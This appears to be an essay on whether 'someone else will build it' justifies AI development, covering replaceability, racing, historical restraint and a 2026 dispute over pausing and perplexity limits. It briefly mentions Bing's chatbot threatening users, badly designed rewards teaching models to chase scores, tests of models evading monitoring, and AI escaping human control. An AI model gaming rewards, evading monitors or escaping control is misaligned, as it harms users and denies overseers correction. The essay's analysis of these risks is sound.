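Evidence on whether RLHF was easy to replace is still poor. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Habryka took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But he was guessing how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter thought the company had done the alternative training badly. Meta used RLHF for its Llama 2 chatbot that July, but only after seeing ChatGPT succeed.

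The companies have since become much more worried about speed. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace", and Altman agreed. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2023 post, where it wrote that developers would probably need to slow down at critical moments. Alexander doubted that they would, and this is the first real test of that doubt.

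The pauses so far are short compared with the years that may have been lost to the early rush. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

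The six-week pause will probably delay Anthropic's next model by less than six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. If they save two weeks, the model will be four weeks late. The best model available to the public may not be late at all unless Anthropic's rivals pause too.

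## Whether "someone else will build it" is a reason to build

A developer that pauses alone may only hand its lead to its rivals. Many people who build AI treat this as a reason to keep building it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Someone will build the technology, whatever I do.
2. If I refuse, it will arrive at about the same time and in about the same form.
3. If I take part, I gain money, or some influence over how it turns out.
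4. So I may take part, and perhaps I should.

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, make the boldest version of this argument. They write that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. They want to hasten it because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and great wealth.

People at safety-minded companies make a more worried version of this argument. Amodei argues that when many developers could build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, and that a careful company at the frontier can show the others what is possible. He calls this a "race to the top". The AI commentator Zvi quotes his main example in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When new recruits say that one of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned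 down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Both versions need an exception to step 2, because Mechanize's work has to bring automation sooner, and Anthropic's has to make AI safer, than would happen without them. If another company would have done the same thing at the same time, Mechanize and Anthropic could gain only money by doing it themselves.

### Certain to come, but when?

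A technology's certain arrival doesn't settle whether it's harmless to bring it forward, just as the certainty of death doesn't excuse murder. A commenter on Kulveit's post about Mechanize used the example of a car travelling at 60 miles an hour. The driver can stop it by braking slowly or by hitting a wall, and the difference matters to the passengers.

Drago thinks people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. In his view, the founders of Mechanize don't behave as if automation were inevitable, because their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. He compares them to Karl Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it, and to John Calvin, who taught that God had already chosen whom to save but kept preaching.

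The best answer is that effort can change when a technology arrives. Commenting on Kulveit's post, Barnett wrote that faster AI development could save billions of lives through medical breakthroughs. Someone certain that a malaria vaccine would be perfected by 2060 would still have a good reason to work on it now. Marx made a similar point in the preface to *Capital*, where he wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

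This answers Drago's charge of inconsistency, but it also means Mechanize can't use inevitability as an excuse. If its engineers bring automation forward by a month, they deserve credit for the lives saved in that month and blame for the harm done. Barnett himself has guessed that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years. He expects investments, welfare and charity to support people if that happens. He may be right, but he still has to defend the earlier date on its merits.

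### When one researcher leaves

Replaceability is a matter of degree. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 equally good researchers and does a quarter of all the work towards general AI. One of them leaves, and the laboratory hires someone 90 per cent as good. The laboratory loses 0.01 per cent of its work and the field loses 0.0025 per cent. If general AI was five years away and depended only on researchers' work, it would arrive about an hour later, or about eleven hours later if the laboratory had hired nobody.

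Even an hour's delay could matter, because the stakes are large. If general AI prevented 6 million deaths a year, delaying it by an hour would lead to about 685 more deaths. If the world badly needed more time to prepare, the same delay could do more good than harm. So the small size of one person's share isn't enough reason to ignore it.

The calculation also leaves out where the replacement came from. Suppose the person who left did 100 units of work a year. The laboratory replaces them with a rival's researcher, who does 90, and the rival fills its vacancy with a university scientist, who does 75. The laboratory loses 10 units and the rival loses 15, so the field loses 25. This total is the gap between the person who left and the last person hired, who would otherwise have done something else. If a field can train newcomers quickly, the gap may be small.

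AI companies seem to find good people very scarce. Drago cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, and had to add another half a billion before the researcher accepted. But a company might offer that much even if the next candidate were nearly as good. If a researcher's work is worth $15 billion to a company, hiring someone 90 per cent as good costs it $1.5 billion.

A resignation can also influence whether other people stay at or join a company. Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will see them as the villains, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. If one public resignation leads ten others to leave or turn down jobs, its effect is many times larger than the simple calculation implies.

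People who leave usually take other work, and replaceability matters there too. If a researcher moves to a small organisation and does 100 units of work where the next best applicant would have done 60, the move adds 40 units. At a famous company with thousands of applicants, the same researcher might add only 10. This is a reason to prefer neglected work, whether or not the famous company does any harm.

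Being replaceable reduces the good a person does as well as the harm. A safety researcher who says that a rival would do any harmful work anyway should also ask whether somebody else would do the safety work. The answers can differ, since a company may have plenty of applicants who can make its models more capable and very few who would tell its managers to delay a release.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers feel their companies must either stop and let "less conscientious people take their place" or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton left for METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI companies' systems.

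The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, could have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and push the research along faster. Accepting looks right if only the consequences count. Williams thought this reasoning misses how much it matters that George himself would be doing the work, against convictions central to his life.

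Many people share that intuition in simpler cases. A hired killer can't escape conviction by showing that the client had another killer ready. Drago compares "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". Anyone who cares only about consequences can reject the intuition, but they then need to know how good the replacement would be, not just that there would be one.

### When everyone reasons this way

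The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now does any one villager noticeable harm, but the villagers still have no lunch.

Developers who each consider only their own replaceability can make the same mistake. In the race between five developers who would each need ten years alone, the departure of any one would cause an average delay of only six months. But if they leave one after another, each departure causes a longer delay than the last, so the total is more than the two and a half years that five six-month delays would add up to.

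| Developers remaining | Average wait | Delay added by the latest departure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| 2 | 5 years | 20 months |
| 1 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 0 | No end | No end |

Each developer's estimate of six months was correct as long as the other four stayed, but it was a poor guide to what all five could achieve together.

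How hard it would be for them to stop together depends on what each of them wants. If each would stop as long as the others did, they mainly need a way to check on each other. If each would secretly prefer to carry on while the others stopped, they also need penalties. Benton adds that companies would currently risk prosecution or lawsuits under competition law if they agreed to hold back together.

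### When a careful developer joins

The case for a safety-minded company depends on whether its care lowers the risk by more than the speed it adds to the race raises it. Suppose four careless developers are racing, each of whom would need ten years alone. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if one of them wins, but 6 per cent if a careful developer of equal ability joins and wins. Each extra year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point, whoever wins.

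If the careful developer joins, it has a one-in-five chance of winning, which lowers the risk by 0.8 points on average. Joining also brings the technology forward by six months, which raises the risk by 0.5 points, so the risk falls by 0.3 points overall.

Suppose the four rivals respond to the newcomer by working a quarter faster. The newcomer's chance of winning falls to one in six, so its care lowers the risk by only about 0.7 points. The technology also arrives ten months sooner than it would have without the newcomer, which adds about 0.8 points, so joining makes the world slightly more dangerous. But if the newcomer's example also leads each rival to reduce its own risk by half a point, joining is worthwhile again.

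The numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides need to find out. Amodei's stories about recruits are some evidence that rivals copy good practices. Zvi worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think will please the company. He also thinks Anthropic's race to build superintelligence encourages others to race, and that a company in second place could set the same example of good practices.

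Anthropic's record offers some support for both sides. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is highly critical of the company, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic's stock market filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. A company that only wanted to set an example wouldn't need that advantage, though it may need investors to stay near the frontier.

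### Predictions that help themselves come true

A confident prediction can attract the money and staff that make it come true. In *The inevitability fetish*, the blogger jodi7768 argues that technology leaders keep calling AI inevitable because they need billions from investors for something whose uses they have yet to develop.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw no technical obstacles to further progress "as long as we give it the resources it needs". He said the leading laboratories were backing this prediction with tens of billions of dollars for training that year, and he expected hundreds of billions the next.

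Suppose a chip maker will build a new factory only if it expects AI companies to order the chips, and the AI companies will plan larger models only if they expect the factory to exist. Both sides could go ahead, or both could hold back, and either decision would look sensible in hindsight. If both hear that larger models are inevitable, they are more likely to go ahead.

The belief that someone else will build it also affects who stays in the job. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Yoshua Bengio, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues, who accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. People who think this way may help the race continue even if they would prefer that there were no race.

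Money and belief can't make every technology succeed, though. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 because it expected people to spend much of their time in virtual worlds. The division building them has since lost more than $60 billion, and headsets remain a niche product. AI kept attracting money partly because larger models kept working better. So claims that powerful AI is inevitable have probably done more to speed up its arrival than to affect whether anyone would ever build it.

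### When people have held back

Barnett and colleagues expect restraint to fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. The evidence for this from five familiar cases is mixed.

| Technology | What happened | Was there a good substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Nobody is known to have cloned a person since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 | Yes, for most people who want children; no, for copying an exceptional person |
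| Germline editing, which changes DNA that children will pass on | He Jiankui announced the first edited babies in 2018, and a Chinese court jailed him | Usually, because parents can screen embryos for inherited diseases |
| Supersonic airliners | Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 | Yes, ordinary jets are slower but much cheaper |
| Nuclear power | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from them | Partly, though coal and gas pollute the air and warm the climate |
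| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | For countries that can rely on a nuclear-armed ally |

Supersonic airliners are the weakest example of restraint. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which closed many possible routes. But Concorde burned so much fuel that few passengers could afford a ticket, so most airlines would probably have avoided it even without the ban.

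Cloning is a better example. Barnett and colleagues reply that a clone takes decades to grow up, so cloning offers no quick advantage, and that we can learn little from a single generation of restraint. A commenter under Kulveit's post objected that copies of the greatest mathematicians would be an immense advantage, and that a one-generation delay could be very useful if the technology were superintelligence. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that restraint never lasts, they could be wrong that it achieves nothing.

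Germline editing shows that restraint can slow a field even when someone breaks the rules. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui's experiment, and few have openly tried to repeat it. Parents at risk of passing on a disease usually have another option, so fewer people had a strong reason to follow him. Companies that want to sell enhanced intelligence or health may push harder against the rules.

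The history of nuclear power suggests that countries can turn down a technology even when the substitute isn't very good. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills far more people than nuclear accidents have, but voters and governments in several countries still preferred coal and gas to new reactors. France had the same technology available and chose to build reactors.

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as proof that restraint fails. If we ask only whether somebody built the bomb, we miss most of what people achieved by limiting it. Restraint did not prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, and nine countries now have them. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. South Africa built six and dismantled them, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure. The world's stockpile has fallen from about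 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its own programme while only the Americans knew how to make a bomb, so it had little reason to trust the offer. A similar problem could arise if the leading AI developer proposed a freeze.

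The other failures on Mechanize's list are evidence about copying. Catholic rulers tried to control the printing press, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case the technology already existed, and people could smuggle a design or share a file, so these examples are weak evidence about whether people can decline to invent something. Even copying can take a long time. Another commenter under Kulveit's post noted that China kept silk production from spreading westward for centuries.

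Katja Grace gave further examples in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, including the American drug regulator's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year. Antibiotics work against them, but many patients in poor countries don't get treated in time. People held back a valuable technology for decades although it had no good substitute, and they probably shouldn't have. The case still fits Mechanize's broader rule, because no country expected to become rich or powerful quickly from the vaccine.

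By that rule, general AI should be very hard to restrain. Drago hopes that tools which help workers could compete with systems that replace them, but a company that could run a thousand automated workers would quickly gain an advantage over one that couldn't. In this respect AI resembles nuclear weapons more than cloning. Restraint could be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons, though, because a government keeps control of a bomb it builds, while a developer that loses control of its AI gains nothing by being first. Leaders who think they are likely to lose control have a selfish reason to slow down.

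### The dispute of autumn 2026

Coxon's resignation in September started an unusually public argument about who should stop. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

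On 8 October Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He granted that their staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to release. He rejected the argument that each company, or each country, must build advanced AI before a less responsible rival does.

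Bengio's advice that safety researchers leave their companies makes most sense if other people could easily do their current work but not the work they would move to. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that stays under human control. When he wrote that it lacked time and people, Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. That is a good case for joining LawZero, but the case for leaving a company is weaker if it would fill the vacancy with somebody less willing to object.

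He also regrets his own earlier research, and wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to warnings sooner. Others would soon have done some of that work without him. He co-wrote the 2014 paper on attention, which came out seven weeks before DeepMind's system, so the idea would have arrived at almost the same time if he alone had stopped. Persuading a large part of the field to stop with him could have had a much greater effect.

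On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of academics and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They objected that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, said Anthropic was "driving the race", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Tegmark's charge assumes that Anthropic makes the whole field faster. If another company would otherwise have taken its place, Anthropic might still be dishonest or reckless, but it wouldn't be speeding up the race.

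The signatories don't all need to share that assumption. They include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster progress. They do agree that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to gain money and power.

Critics also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Such a pause looks pointless if you expect rivals to take over the work immediately. Tech Trenches had mocked an earlier promise to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". That criticism is fair if nobody tries to get the rivals to join, but a conditional promise can also lead to an agreement, because no company has to slow down first.

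Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such an agreement on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want common standards to avoid putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*).

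Altman and Brockman therefore treat a single company as partly replaceable. If OpenAI stopped alone, others would gain ground, but if all the leading developers accepted the same limits, nobody of equal ability could take over. OpenAI has still behaved as if acting alone has some use. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company accepted a "real competitive cost" for its September pause without knowing what standards its rivals followed. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of the future, and a company that meant this could not use "someone else will build it" as an excuse.

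OpenAI suggested basing the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (lower is better). Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that developers could use reinforcement learning to make models much more capable without changing this score.

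The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, from IT之家, gives the figures Kaplan used. "Loss" here is another way to express perplexity, and the capability score combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

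Kaplan's objection is about replacing methods rather than replacing people. If an agreement blocks one route to better models, developers will put more effort into another. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best ones, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. A limit on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies equally to the leading companies, especially if a limit made them concentrate on other methods.

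Halving the speed would still turn two years into four, which is far more time than any company has gained by pausing alone. Kaplan would combine several measures, including direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build its successor. The auditors may matter most, because without them a rival deciding whether to slow down too has only the company's word that it has done so. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it delayed or will see the new one.
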